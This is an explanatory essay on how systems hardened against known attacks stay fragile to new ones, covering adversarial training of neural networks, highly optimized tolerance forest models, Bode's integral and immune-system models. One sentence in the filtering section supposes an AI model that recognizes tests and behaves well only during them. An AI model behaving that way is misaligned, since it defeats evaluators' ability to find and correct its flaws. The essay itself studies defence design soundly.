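# Robust-yet-fragile systems: how adapting to adversaries can leave hidden failures, and whether ensembles help

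## What it means for a defended system to be robust yet fragile

A system is robust yet fragile when it resists the disturbances that shaped it and is unusually sensitive to others. Writers on complex systems apply the phrase to living cells, aircraft and the Internet. It also fits defences that are deliberately attacked and then repaired after each attack. Each repair improves the defence's record, but that record may be a poor guide to how the defence will handle the next attack.

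An imaginary company retrains its mail filter each week on the previous week's fraudulent messages, and after a year the filter stops 99 in every 100. Then someone writes a new kind of fraudulent message, and every message of that kind gets through until the company retrains the filter. The company could not have seen this weakness in its figures, which covered only the kinds of message that people had already sent. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical parameters, have the same weakness. According to the survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019), adding known attacks to a network's training data is a familiar defence, but it doesn't guarantee protection against new kinds of attack.

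### Robust to what?

We can't judge whether the filter is robust until we specify what it must withstand. Alderson and Doyle (2010), in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, define a property of a system as robust if it stays the same under a stated set of perturbations. *Structural Robustness and Vulnerability of Networks* (2024) uses bacteria as an example. To judge whether bacteria are robust, we have to choose a species, a function such as moving, growing or reproducing, a disturbance such as heat or lack of food, and a way to measure the change. Calling a system fragile requires the same details. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, give a similar account for machine learning and include a tolerance, the amount of change that users can accept. The tolerance is small for a model that helps doctors make decisions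 and larger for one that catches e-mail from fraudulent academic publishers.

On this definition, the filter is robust to last year's attacks and fragile to the new one without contradiction, just as a raincoat keeps out rain but does not stop knives. The combination is interesting only if the robustness and fragility are connected, and Alderson and Doyle hold that they are. In their view, highly evolved systems grow complicated mainly to become robust, and the added machinery creates new fragility.

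When the disturbance comes from a person, the defender describes it with a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and can do. The company might assume that the sender wants money, can write any text and has never seen the filter's code. A sender with a stolen copy of the filter falls outside that model, and the company's tests don't show whether the filter would stop him. A recurrent threat is a kind of attack or hazard that has occurred often enough to shape the system, as last year's fraud shaped the filter.

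A hidden failure mode is a condition that makes a system fail badly and that past attacks and tests did not reveal. *Big is Fragile* (2016), an essay on large systems, distinguishes apparent fragility from hidden fragility, which comes as a surprise and can break a seemingly robust system at a low threshold. The failure mode is hidden because defenders don't know about it, and the input that triggers it may be quite ordinary. *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, an early paper on Carlson and Doyle's account of how optimizing against expected hazards makes a system sensitive to unexpected ones, gives one reason defenders overlook such conditions. A well-designed system behaves simply from day to day, so people forget its complicated design and underestimate how much that design determines what the system is sensitive to.

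### Why an attacker differs from lightning

A forester planning firebreaks can use last century's lightning strikes as a fair guide to next year's, because gaps in the firebreaks don't affect where lightning strikes. They do affect where an arsonist sets a fire, because he will search for a gap.

The US Department of Homeland Security makes much the same distinction in its *Risk Lexicon* (DHS, 2010), which defines a threat as directed at something and a hazard as undirected. DHS estimates the likelihood of natural hazards from the frequency of past events. It uses the term "adaptive risk" for harm that people cause on purpose, since people can change their behaviour in response to protective measures. Here, an adaptive adversary is an attacker who studies the defence and chooses the attack to suit it.

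Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how such an attacker can make a forecast wrong by acting on it. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and the attacker reads the ranking. He skips the top two because the defender may have prepared for them, skips the bottom two because they will probably fail, and carries out the middle one. The experts' ranking has therefore reduced the probability of the attacks they called most likely to zero.

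A second example from Brown and Cox shows that secrecy does not solve the problem. An attacker must choose between plan A, which both sides believe has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which they believe has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can spend the whole budget on one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000. B is more likely to succeed, so a conventional analysis puts the whole budget there. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, he will switch to A when it won't, and A will be undefended. Brown and Cox calculate that in this case splitting the budget saves 576,000 lives on average, while concentrating it on B saves 540,000.

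Their probabilities also yield the expected deaths when the attacker can learn nothing, and when he can learn about both plans and prefers A if both would succeed:

| Defence | No research possible | Research on B only | Research on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole budget against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Budget split | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Against an attacker with no more information than the defender, concentrating on B is twice as good as splitting. Concentrating gets steadily worse as the attacker learns more, even though the plans, the budget and the prior odds stay the same.

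Expected loss, the average damage over a stated mix of threats, differs here from worst-case loss, the damage from the threat that hurts most. A defender who knows the mix can sensibly minimize expected loss. If the defender doesn't know the mix, Brown and Cox advise minimizing the largest expected loss over all the attack probabilities that fit what the defender does know. In the table, this means splitting the budget. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, derive a similar contrast for a defender with many sites. The best policy against chance concentrates resources on the sites where they have the most effect, while the best policy against a strategic opponent spreads them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site.

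The past is still useful evidence about people. Brown and Cox find that the concentrated defence is correct when research could barely shift the attacker's estimates, and many real attackers presumably repeat whatever worked last time. But it is dangerous to treat the mix of threats as fixed. The mail filter's log contained none of the new kind of message, so that kind added nothing to the filter's expected loss, and retraining on the log gave no reason to guard against it. Its share may approach 100% once senders discover that it works.

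The company then retrains, and the senders look for something else. These repeated rounds, in which attacker and defender each change in response to the other, are called co-evolution. The data the defender collects in each round come from people reacting to the previous version of the defence.

### Training a model on attacks against itself

The company in the example waits for outsiders to attack. Adversarial training instead attacks the model during training, so that the model learns to withstand attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard formulation, using image classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a picture.

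Training begins with a loss, a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong. The designers also choose a set of allowed changes to the input, for instance any change that alters no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Then a loop of two steps runs many times:

1. For each training picture, search the allowed set for the change that raises the loss most.
2. Adjust the model's parameters slightly so that the loss on the changed pictures falls.

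Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, still describes the technique in these two steps. Mądry and colleagues write the goal of the whole procedure as one expression:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \underset{(x,\,y)\ \text{from}\ D}{\text{average}}\;\; \max_{\delta\ \text{in}\ S}\;\; L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here *x* is a picture and *y* its correct label, both drawn from *D*, the distribution of pictures the model will receive. The model's parameters are θ, the change to the picture is δ, the set of allowed changes is *S* and the loss is *L*. In the inner "max", the attacker chooses the allowed change that makes the loss on a given picture as large as possible. In the outer "min", the defender chooses the parameters that make the average of those worst losses over all pictures as small as possible.

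Adversarial training is stronger than the mail filter's weekly retraining because it computes new attacks against the current model at every step, while the filter learns from old messages that got past an earlier version of it. If the final loss is close to zero for every change in *S*, by definition no allowed attack succeeds. Mądry and colleagues correctly call this a guarantee, but it leaves two places where failures can go unnoticed.

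One of them is inside *S*. Nobody can search the allowed set completely, so the first step of the loop only approximates the worst change. When Mądry and colleagues allowed large changes and trained networks with a crude search that takes a single large step, the networks overfitted to the narrow range of attacks it produces. These networks had no resistance to a search that takes many small steps within the same set. The many-step search seems to come much closer to the true worst case. The team started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and it reached similar losses each time, with no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that an isolated worse point could still exist.

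Failures can also lie outside *S*, because the formula covers only the changes that the designers allowed. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the team permitted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An ordinarily trained network fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% under even the one-step attack, while the adversarially trained network still classified 89.3% of digits correctly under the strongest attack in their tests. Its accuracy dropped sharply when the team allowed changes slightly larger than 0.3. However, it kept considerable resistance to a kind of change it had not trained against, in which the limit applies to the total size of the change across the picture instead of to each pixel. Resistance can therefore extend somewhat beyond the set used in training, but how far it extends has to be tested.

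In threat-model terms, *S* covers only what the attacker can do to the input. The designers still have to decide whether *S* resembles what real attackers will try, and training cannot correct a bad choice of *S*.

### Three claims that people run together

People who call a defended system robust yet fragile may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that repeated attack and repair leave hidden failures behind. The new kind of fraud would have got past the mail filter on its first day, but nobody happened to send it. One successful new attack is enough to show this for a particular system.

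A stronger claim is that the repairs create failures. Perhaps a year of retraining taught the filter to rely on features that last year's fraud shared, and this opened a gap that the original filter did not have. The company could check by sending the new message to the version from the first week. If the old filter stops it and the current one lets it through, retraining created the gap. Testing only the current filter would not show whether the gap was there from the start.

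Alderson and Doyle defend the stronger claim for organisms and infrastructure. They describe a spiral in which engineers or evolution respond to each fragility by adding complexity, which brings both new robustness and new fragilities. One of their examples is human metabolism, where the controls that kept glucose flowing to the brain of a fasting hunter-gatherer are also involved in diabetes and obesity. *The Hidden Fragility of Complex Systems* (2020) goes further and states that the way people build complex systems inevitably makes them fragile, but it assumes this rather than demonstrating it. It is an open question whether classifiers develop fragilities in the same way. Adversarial training does have drawbacks. Cresswell lists lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and wider gaps in performance between classes. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues on small colour photographs, accuracy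 on unaltered pictures fell from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training. But ordinary tests reveal drawbacks like these, so they do not yet amount to new hidden failures.

The strongest claim is that no remedy removes the failures. A long run of broken defences makes this plausible but does not prove it, because the next defence might hold. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI wrote that it knew of no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Even so, it put the chance that nobody ever solves the problem at only 35%, counting the problem as solved if attackers could not in practice exploit a system to catastrophic effect. A proof of impossibility would be better evidence. Alderson and Doyle point to mathematical limits of that kind in engineering, such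 as Bode's integral formula, which restricts how robust a feedback controller can be. They add that each of these theories rests on its own special assumptions, so a limit on controllers does not automatically apply to a mail filter.

There are three competing views of what to expect from a defended system. The first is that adaptation itself makes a system fragile, because the changes that fit it to the attacks it has met also expose it to others. The second is that defenders can remove this fragility by red-teaming, which means repeatedly attacking their own system with enough variety to find its failures, and then training those failures away. The third is that an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models or detectors into one decision, can stay safe even if each member has hidden failures, as long as the members do not fail on the same inputs.

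## The argument that optimizing against known hazards creates fragility to others

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control engineer John Doyle give the most precise version of the argument that adaptation itself makes a system fragile. In their account, called highly optimized tolerance (HOT), design or evolution tunes a system to do well against expected hazards with limited means. The specialized structure that results, they argue, makes the system fragile to unexpected hazards and sensitive to small flaws in its own construction. They illustrate this with a toy model of a forest.

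### A forest planted against known sparks

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, the forest is a square grid of 32 by 32 cells, each of which either holds a tree or stands empty. A single spark lands somewhere. If it lands on an empty cell, nothing burns. If it lands on a tree, the fire spreads to the trees directly above, below and beside it, then to their neighbours, until the whole connected patch has burned. Empty cells are the only firebreaks. The forester wants the highest yield, which is the share of cells that still hold trees after the fire, averaged over all the places where the spark might land:

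$$\text{yield} = \text{share of cells planted} - \text{average share burned}$$

Each firebreak cell costs the forester one tree, but may save many more.

The forester knows how likely a spark is on every cell, perhaps from records of past fires. Carlson and Doyle chose a distribution that puts most sparks near one corner. By their formula, a spark is more than 10²⁰ times as likely in that corner as in the opposite one.

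The procedure starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield at that step. Some cells stay empty because a tree there would join two patches into one. Eventually only those cells are left, and planting them lowers the yield. The procedure tries only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, yet it reaches yields above 0.9, so on average more than nine cells in ten still hold a tree after the fire. Random planting does much worse because, above a critical density, most of the trees belong to one connected mass that a single spark can destroy.

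The optimized forest has many firebreaks and small patches where sparks are common, and few firebreaks and large patches where they are rare. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) derived the best patch sizes for a continuous version of the forest. In two dimensions, the best patch area is proportional to the spark probability to the power of minus two-thirds, so a region where sparks are 1,000 times rarer gets patches with 100 times the area.

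This is a sensible use of firebreaks as long as the sparks keep to the expected pattern. If they start to fall evenly across the grid while the trees stay where they are, the chance that a patch burns depends only on its area, so the largest patches burn most often. A patch covering 40% of the grid, which might hardly ever have burned before, now burns in 40% of fires. That patch alone accounts for an average loss of 16% of the grid per fire.

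A small flaw can also do great damage. If a tree grows in one firebreak cell, fire can cross there and burn the patches on both sides. If sparks are common in one patch and rare in the other, the second patch is no longer protected by its location. In a random forest, by contrast, such small changes do not alter the distribution of fire sizes.

Protection becomes more lopsided as the forester's expectations about where sparks will land become more precise and more uneven. A forester who thought sparks were equally likely everywhere would divide the forest into equal patches and neglect no region. A forester who knew exactly where the spark would land could leave that one cell empty, plant all the others and lose nothing, but a spark on any other cell would then burn the whole forest.

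Carlson and Doyle also mention that the forester can design for gaps or for several sparks at once by accepting a lower yield, for example by planting fewer trees than would maximize it. They stress that the model does not realistically represent any particular system and has at best a remote connection with forest management.

### The same firebreaks without a forester

Natural selection involves no planning, so the argument applies to biology only if unplanned change can produce the same structure. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) simulated a population of 1,000 forests, each a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The forests began with random layouts, and the program had no rule for building firebreaks. In every generation, each forest produced two copies of itself, and on average one cell in one of the copies changed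 from tree to empty or back. The program then discarded every forest with a yield below 0.4, followed by the least fit of the rest until no more than 1,000 remained.

The population contains two types, which differ only in how the program calculates their fitness. For "tortoises", fitness is the average yield over all possible sparks, weighted by probability. For "hares", it is the yield after the one spark that landed in that generation.

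Both types evolve straight firebreaks, concentrated in the corner where sparks are common. The tortoises also keep a firebreak nearer the corner where sparks are rare. The hares lose theirs, because a hare with trees in those cells has a higher yield in every generation when no spark lands nearby. By the time a spark does land there, the hares are almost identical, so their yields fall below 0.4 together.

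In the main version of the simulation, the rules reserve 50 places for each type, so neither can disappear. The hares occupy nearly all the remaining space until a rare spark cuts them back to 50. The tortoises then multiply, but the hares soon crowd them out again. Without reserved places, one type takes over within about ten generations, mostly by luck. Tortoises survive indefinitely if they take over, while hares evolve faster, reach higher densities and finally go extinct.

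The hares are a clear case of adaptation creating a failure as well as leaving one behind, because selection removed protection from the quiet corner. As with the mail filter, only recent attacks determine which changes survive.

It is harder to find a real counterpart for the tortoises, since their fitness depends on a complete list of sparks with the correct probabilities. But Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the tortoises with forests that met one spark at a time, like hares, but mutated slowly, though these forests took longer to develop firebreaks. Presumably slow mutation helps because each layout meets more sparks before it changes, so a rare spark is more likely to be among them.

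In another variant, forests could migrate between a habitat where sparks fell unevenly and one where they fell evenly. The even habitat produced generalists with a roughly regular grid of firebreaks. When a rare spark wiped out the specialists in the uneven habitat, generalists that had moved there flourished, but they then evolved into specialists and lost their protection against the next rare spark.

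Zhou and colleagues call the model a severe abstraction of biology. The pattern of sparks also doesn't change in response to the firebreaks, whereas in models of the immune system the germs can evolve as well.

### Two threats and one budget

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle analyse a related model with almost no geometry. A defender divides a fixed budget among several threats, and the loss from each threat falls as its share of the budget rises.

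Take two threats. When an attack comes, it is A with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.01. The loss from a threat is 1/*r*, where *r* is its share of the budget, so a threat that receives the whole budget costs 1, and one that receives a tenth costs 10. (Manning and colleagues subtract 1 from this, so that a full share reduces the loss to zero, but the best division stays the same.) The defender minimizes

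$$\frac{0.99}{r_A} + \frac{0.01}{r_B}, \qquad r_A + r_B = 1$$

The budget is best divided when a little extra spending would bring the same benefit on either threat, because shifting budget between them then brings no gain. For a threat with probability *p* and budget share *r*, that benefit is *p*/*r*², so the best shares are proportional to the square roots of the probabilities. The roots are about 0.995 and 0.1, and dividing each by their sum gives shares of 0.909 and 0.091.

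The table compares this plan with an equal split and with a plan that simply follows the frequencies in the defender's records:

| Plan | Share for A | Share for B | Loss from A | Loss from B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares follow frequency | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Smallest expected loss | 0.909 | 0.091 | 1.10 | 10.95 | 1.20 |
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

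Minimizing expected loss gives B about a tenth as much as A, which is more than B would get in proportion to its frequency, since A is 99 times as likely. Even so, the worst-case loss, which occurs under B, is 10.95, more than five times the loss of 2 under an equal split. The loss from A is lower than it would be under an equal split.

The optimized plan has a lower expected loss than equal shares only while B's probability stays below about 9%. An attacker who can choose between A and B may always choose B, and the defender who expected an average loss of 1.20 then loses 10.95 every time.

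Suppose there is a third threat, C, that nobody has listed, so none of these plans gives it a share. Under the formula, the loss grows without limit as a share approaches zero, so in practice the defender loses everything C can reach. Equal shares protect the defender against wrong probabilities for A and B, but not against an incomplete list. The optimization didn't create the weakness to C, because the equal split would also have given C nothing.

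The hard part for the defender is thinking of C, since listing it would raise expected loss very little. If the defender gives C a probability of 0.0001, taken from B's, and minimizes expected loss again, C receives 0.9% of the budget. This limits the loss from C to about 110, and expected loss rises from 1.20 to 1.22.

The conflict between A and B also depends on the fixed budget. With an 82% larger budget, the defender could give B the same 0.909 units as A and lose only 1.10 to either. The model therefore contains no law of constant fragility, which would have to hold however skilfully the defender chose.

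### A theorem from control engineering

Control engineering does have a law of this kind, for systems with negative feedback, which use their own output to correct themselves. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, introduces the subject through telephone amplifiers. In the 1920s their vacuum tubes drifted so much that somebody had to adjust them every hour. In 1927 Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, had the idea of feeding part of the output back into the input with its sign reversed. If the bare amplifier multiplies a signal by *A* and a fraction β of the output returns, the whole circuit multiplies the signal by

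$$\frac{A}{1 + A\beta} \approx \frac{1}{\beta} \quad \text{when } A\beta \text{ is large}$$

Drift in *A* then hardly affects the output, but errors in β still do. Two resistors set β, and in Khammash's example a 1% change in either one changes the output by about 0.9%. This tradeoff is worthwhile because accurate resistors are much easier to make than accurate amplifiers.

The trade-off becomes strict when the disturbances vary over time. Engineers describe a disturbance by its frequency ω, which is low for slow changes and high for fast ones. They write |*S*(ω)| for the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at that frequency. A factor of 0.5 means that feedback halves the effect, and a factor of 2 means that it doubles it. Hendrik Bode's sensitivity integral states that, under certain conditions,

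$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(\omega)|\, d\omega = 0$$

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. If feedback halves disturbances over some range of frequencies, it has to amplify them at other frequencies, for example by doubling them over a range of the same width or by increasing them 10% over a range about seven times as wide. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the curve down in one place raises it in another.

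Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, and Frazzoli (2011), in *Bode Integral*, give the conditions, which in plain terms are:

- The system is linear and does not change over time. Doubling the input doubles the output, and the same input has the same effect tomorrow as today.
- With feedback connected, the system is stable, so disturbances die away.
- The system has no instability that feedback must suppress.
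- The response around the feedback loop falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency when frequencies are high. In technical terms, the loop has at least two more poles than zeros.

The balance changes when some of these conditions fail. If the system is unstable without feedback, as some aircraft are, the integral is positive and amplification outweighs reduction. If the loop's response falls more slowly at high frequencies, the integral can be negative, which means reduction outweighs amplification. Emami-Naeini and de Roover work through an example in which it is −π/2.

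Even when the integral is zero, it does not determine how large the amplification will be at the worst frequency. In principle, a designer can spread slight amplification over a very wide range of high frequencies. Real equipment rarely responds fast enough for that, so the amplification is concentrated in a narrower range and may form a tall peak.

Designers can also increase the total robustness available by changing the system's structure. Khammash gives the example of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that could not fly stably without computer control. Several teams from different companies failed to find a controller that met the robustness requirements, and the aircraft flew only because it received an exemption. A more conventional shape would have made the problem much easier. The engineers would still have faced the trade-off, but with more robustness to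 distribute.

Khammash recommends placing the unavoidable fragility at frequencies where disturbances are rare. This works against wind and drifting components, but an attacker who can choose the frequency of a disturbance will look for the one at which the system is most fragile.

Bode's integral is a theorem about linear feedback systems, so it does not cover learned classifiers. A neural network that labels pictures is nonlinear, and no loop returns its output to its input while it works. Retraining a mail filter every week arguably creates a feedback loop, but the filter is still nonlinear, and the senders' changes of tactics violate the theorem's requirement that the same input always have the same effect. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* establishes a related trade-off for networks with linear dynamics, between responding readily to control and staying stable when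 connection strengths change. Neither result shows that making a classifier more resistant to one attack must make it more vulnerable to another.

### A forester who fears large fires

The forest's large patches result partly from the goal of maximizing average yield, which Newman and colleagues question. They compare the forester to a gambler, who is certain to go broke by maximizing total return but can avoid ruin by accepting a lower return. A forester who maximizes average yield will suffer disastrous fires too often, even if every firebreak is intact and the sparks follow the expected pattern.

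Their alternative is a risk-averse forester, who counts a large fire as worse than several small ones that burn the same number of trees. If *s* is the share of the forest that burns, the forester maximizes the average of

$$u(s) = \frac{(1-s)^{\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

With α = 1, every lost tree counts equally and the result is the original HOT forest. With α = −3, a tree lost when half the forest has already burned counts 16 times as much as the first tree lost, and with α = −5 it counts 64 times as much. Newman and colleagues call the resulting designs COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations".

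On a grid of 128 by 128 cells with a bell-shaped distribution of sparks, the HOT forest had a mean yield of 0.904, compared with 0.900 for the risk-averse forest with α = −3 and 0.888 for the one with α = −5. Fires and firebreaks therefore took 9.6%, 10.0% and 11.2% of the forest, respectively. Risk aversion made very large fires much rarer and reduced the chance of losing the entire forest to zero. In this model, at least, a design can avoid the worst disasters and keep most of the benefit of optimizing.

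That comparison used the expected pattern of sparks and intact firebreaks. Newman and colleagues only conjectured that COLD forests would also cope better if the pattern of sparks changed or the firebreaks had gaps. They reasoned that the largest patches are smaller in a COLD forest, so a spark in an unexpected place would burn less, as would a fire that crossed a gap between two patches. The conjecture is plausible for a forest, where a firebreak stops a fire whatever started it.

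They also warn that risk aversion could raise expected loss more in other models, including the resource model behind the two-threat example. In that model, switching from the allocation with the smallest expected loss to equal shares raises expected loss by two-thirds, from 1.20 to 2. A milder choice, minimizing the average squared loss, gives shares of 0.822 and 0.178. The loss from B then falls from 10.95 to 5.63, while expected loss rises by only 5%, to 1.26.

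Even a highly risk-averse defender allocates nothing to the unlisted threat C, because C has a probability of zero in the defender's average. C is less dangerous if the defences are general. For example, a mail filter that blocks a phrase from last month's fraud does nothing against a fraud worded differently, whereas requiring a telephone call before any large payment limits the damage from many kinds of message, including some that nobody has thought of.

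Manning and colleagues, from the HOT camp, accept part of the reply, acknowledging that a cost function that weights large events heavily can cut off the largest ones. It remains uncertain which objective real systems follow. Newman and colleagues expect risk-averse people to prefer COLD designs. They suggest that blind evolution might maximize yield instead, although COLD designs could win over long periods because they survive rare events, much as the tortoises do.

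Fragility also depends on the number of planners. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) replaced the single forester with several players who each pursue their own interests. As the number of players grows, the forest becomes more uniform and its protection follows the expected lightning less closely. With an intermediate number of players, the forest is robust to the expected lightning and not very fragile when the lightning changes. But adding players also gives the distribution of fire sizes a heavier tail.

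### What carries over to real systems

In this argument, only Bode's integral proves that fragility is conserved, and it applies only to linear feedback systems that meet its conditions. The square-root rule for dividing a budget is also proven, but only for a fixed budget and a particular relation between spending and loss. The two forest results come from models, which show that optimization and selection can each create severe fragility to rare or changed hazards. The COLD and many-player forests show that the severity depends on the objective and on who does the planning.

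Carlson and Doyle extend their argument from the forest to organisms, power grids and computer networks by analogy. They note that the Internet tolerates the loss of a router but is extremely sensitive to bugs in network software, and that an organism can withstand large changes in its surroundings yet suffer badly from a change to a single gene. These examples fit the pattern but do not show that optimizing caused the fragility, and Carlson and Doyle concede that the role of design in such systems is hard to measure without going into great detail.

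Some of their evidence is statistical. In HOT models, the frequency of events often follows a power law, falling with size much more slowly than a bell curve would. Many real systems show similar patterns, but so do forests of randomly placed trees near their critical density, and Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential feature of HOT. Different versions of the theory also predict different exponents, so a match with real data is weak evidence. For the number of fires above a given size, Newman and colleagues derived an exponent of −3/2 for the two-dimensional forest, while the resource model of Manning and colleagues predicts −1/2 in two dimensions. Records of real forest fires give about −1/2.

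Biologists have looked for the pattern more directly. Khammash describes an experiment in which researchers exposed yeast cells to salt-like stress that rose and fell at various rates. The cells cope well with a steady rise, but their growth slowed severely at one rate of oscillation. The control system that helps them survive ordinary stress therefore has a hidden weakness. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* reaches a similar conclusion about how tissues regulate their growth. In that study, feedback makes growth less sensitive to quantities such as the number of stem cells, but more sensitive to the reliability of the feedback itself. On that account, good control moves fragility to places where errors are rarer or do less harm.

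Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, examined three computer models of how cells control their division. They varied the models' parameters at random and measured how strongly the behaviour depended on each one. In one model, 13 of 40 mechanisms accounted for 95% of the sensitivity. Sensitivity was much less concentrated in the other two, where the figures were 29 of 44 and 57 of 74. The fragile mechanisms often matched the targets of cancer drugs, which Nayak and colleagues took as support for HOT. The match suggests that the models identified important parts of the cell. But a system that nobody had optimized could also depend more on some parts than on others, so the test is weak evidence about where the fragility came from.

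For the analogy to apply to a trained classifier, training must take some limited resource away from rare inputs to protect common ones, as happens with firebreaks in the forest. That resource could be training time, parameters or training examples, but each of these can be increased. A feature learned from one attack may also help against another, much as one firebreak stops fires from many sparks. The forest analogy gives a reason to look for weaknesses where past attacks were rare, but only experiments on trained models can show whether training made those weaknesses worse.

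## How an adversary that adapts adds failures nobody sees

Unlike the sparks in the forest model, attackers and germs respond to the defence, so each repair changes the threats the system faces next. Adapting to them can leave hidden failures in three ways. In filtering, repairs remove the flaws that attacks expose and leave the ones they miss. In specialization, the system shifts limited resources towards familiar threats and away from others. In decay behind a shield, one strong protection hides the condition of everything behind it, which then deteriorates. Specialization and decay make some part of the system weaker than it was, while filtering only leaves old flaws in place.

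### Filtering: repair leaves the flaws that attacks miss

Take a new system with 100 flaws. In each round of attack, the testers have a 0.9 chance of finding any given one of 90 easy flaws, and a 0.01 chance of finding any given one of 10 hard flaws. Engineers repair everything the testers find and introduce no new flaws. After *n* rounds, the expected number of flaws left is

$$90 \times 0.1^{n} + 10 \times 0.99^{n}$$

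| Round | Flaws found | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left | Hard flaws as a share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1 | 81.1 | 9 | 9.9 | 52% |
| 2 | 8.2 | 0.9 | 9.8 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 9.7 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.009 | 9.6 | 99.9% |

After three rounds about 9.8 flaws remain, and 99% of them are hard to find. That is about 100 times as many as an engineer might reasonably estimate from the test results. Having seen the testers find 81 flaws, then 8, then 1, the engineer would assume that each round finds a tenth as many as the last, which leaves about 0.1 of a flaw. The fourth round will find nothing about 84% of the time, and at this rate the testers would need 69 rounds to find half of the hard flaws.

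Pressure created none of these flaws, and the system is much safer than it was, but the tests now provide less information. The first round found 81% of the flaws in the system, while the fourth found less than 2% of them. If a model recognizes tests and behaves well only during them, the chance of finding that flaw may be close to zero in every round.

A flaw that is hard for the testers to find may be easy for someone who searches differently. An attacker whose method has a 0.5 chance of finding each flaw would find 50 in the original system and about 5 in the repaired one, which is a tenfold improvement, but he may need only one. Having many attackers can also make up for a poor method. A single attacker who searches the repaired system as the testers did has a 16% chance of finding anything, but if 100 such attackers work independently, at least one is almost certain to find a flaw.

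The example assumes perfect repairs. Three rounds involve about 90 repairs, and if one in 20 introduced a new flaw that was hard to find, the system would have about 14 hard-to-find flaws after the third round instead of the original 10. It would still have far fewer flaws in total than it started with, but the repairs would have created some of the flaws that testing misses.

Defences filter attackers in a similar way, removing those they can stop and leaving the rest to multiply. *The potato cyst nematode Globodera pallida overcomes major potato resistance* traces how a parasitic worm came to infect potatoes bred to resist it. All the varieties the researchers tested shared a source of resistance, and the worms overcame it through genetic variation already in their populations. The potatoes were therefore vulnerable to some worms from the start, but this mattered little until farmers planted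 the resistant varieties widely and gave those worms an advantage.

### Specialization: the immune system's fixed number of cells

The immune system produces white blood cells with receptors of many random shapes, and each cell responds best to germs that fit its receptor. Immunologists call cells that have not yet responded to an infection naive. After an infection, some descendants of the responding cells survive as memory cells, which respond faster if the same germ returns. But the body keeps the total number of naive and memory cells roughly constant, so more memory cells mean fewer naive cells to respond to unfamiliar germs.

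Stromberg and Carlson (2006), in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*, built a model of this exchange to study why immunity weakens with age. Their simulated immune system has 33,000 cells spread over a 70-by-70 grid, where each position stands for a receptor shape. There are 36 possible infections, a few common and many rare. The infections are so far apart on the grid that memory of one doesn't help against another.

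The program draws 400 infections at random. After each one, it adds memory cells near the germ's position, reduces the number of naive cells to bring the total back to 33,000, and scatters the naive cells at random. Stromberg and Carlson measure the loss from an infection by adding up the number of germs present over its course. In one example, the loss was 8,860 the first time and 1,525 when the same germ returned.

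This adaptation at first lowers the expected loss, which weights each of the 36 possible infections by its probability. The loss falls until about the 250th infection, then starts to rise, because by the 400th almost no naive cells are left to fight a rare germ when it first arrives. The gap between mild and severe infections widens throughout. Even at the 250th infection, when expected loss is lowest, many rare germs would do more harm than at the start.

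In the two-threat budget, too, giving the common threat a larger share lowered expected loss only up to a point. A planner would stop there, but the simulated immune system adds memory cells with every infection, whether or not more would help the body.

No cell in the model wears out, so the late rise in loss comes entirely from specialization. Stromberg and Carlson accept that deterioration may also contribute to ageing in real immune systems. Their result depends on memory cells lasting indefinitely and on some infections being so rare that they first arrive when naive cells are scarce. The model also leaves out how some immune cells improve their fit to a germ during an infection. Other mixes of common and rare infections gave similar results, although the timing changed. All of these results come from the model, not from observations of patients.

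Unlike the germs in that simulation, those in *Coevolutionary Immune System Dynamics Driving Pathogen Speciation* (Schlesinger, Stromberg and Carlson, 2014) change in response to the immune system. The paper models one infection inside one body, with the shapes of germs and cells arranged along a line. T-cells, a type of white blood cell, kill germs of the matching shape most effectively and germs of similar shapes less well. Most mutant germs land close to their parents on the line, but a few land further away. T-cells multiply when they meet germs that fit them, but once their total exceeds a fixed capacity, T-cells of every shape start to decline, including those unrelated to the infection.

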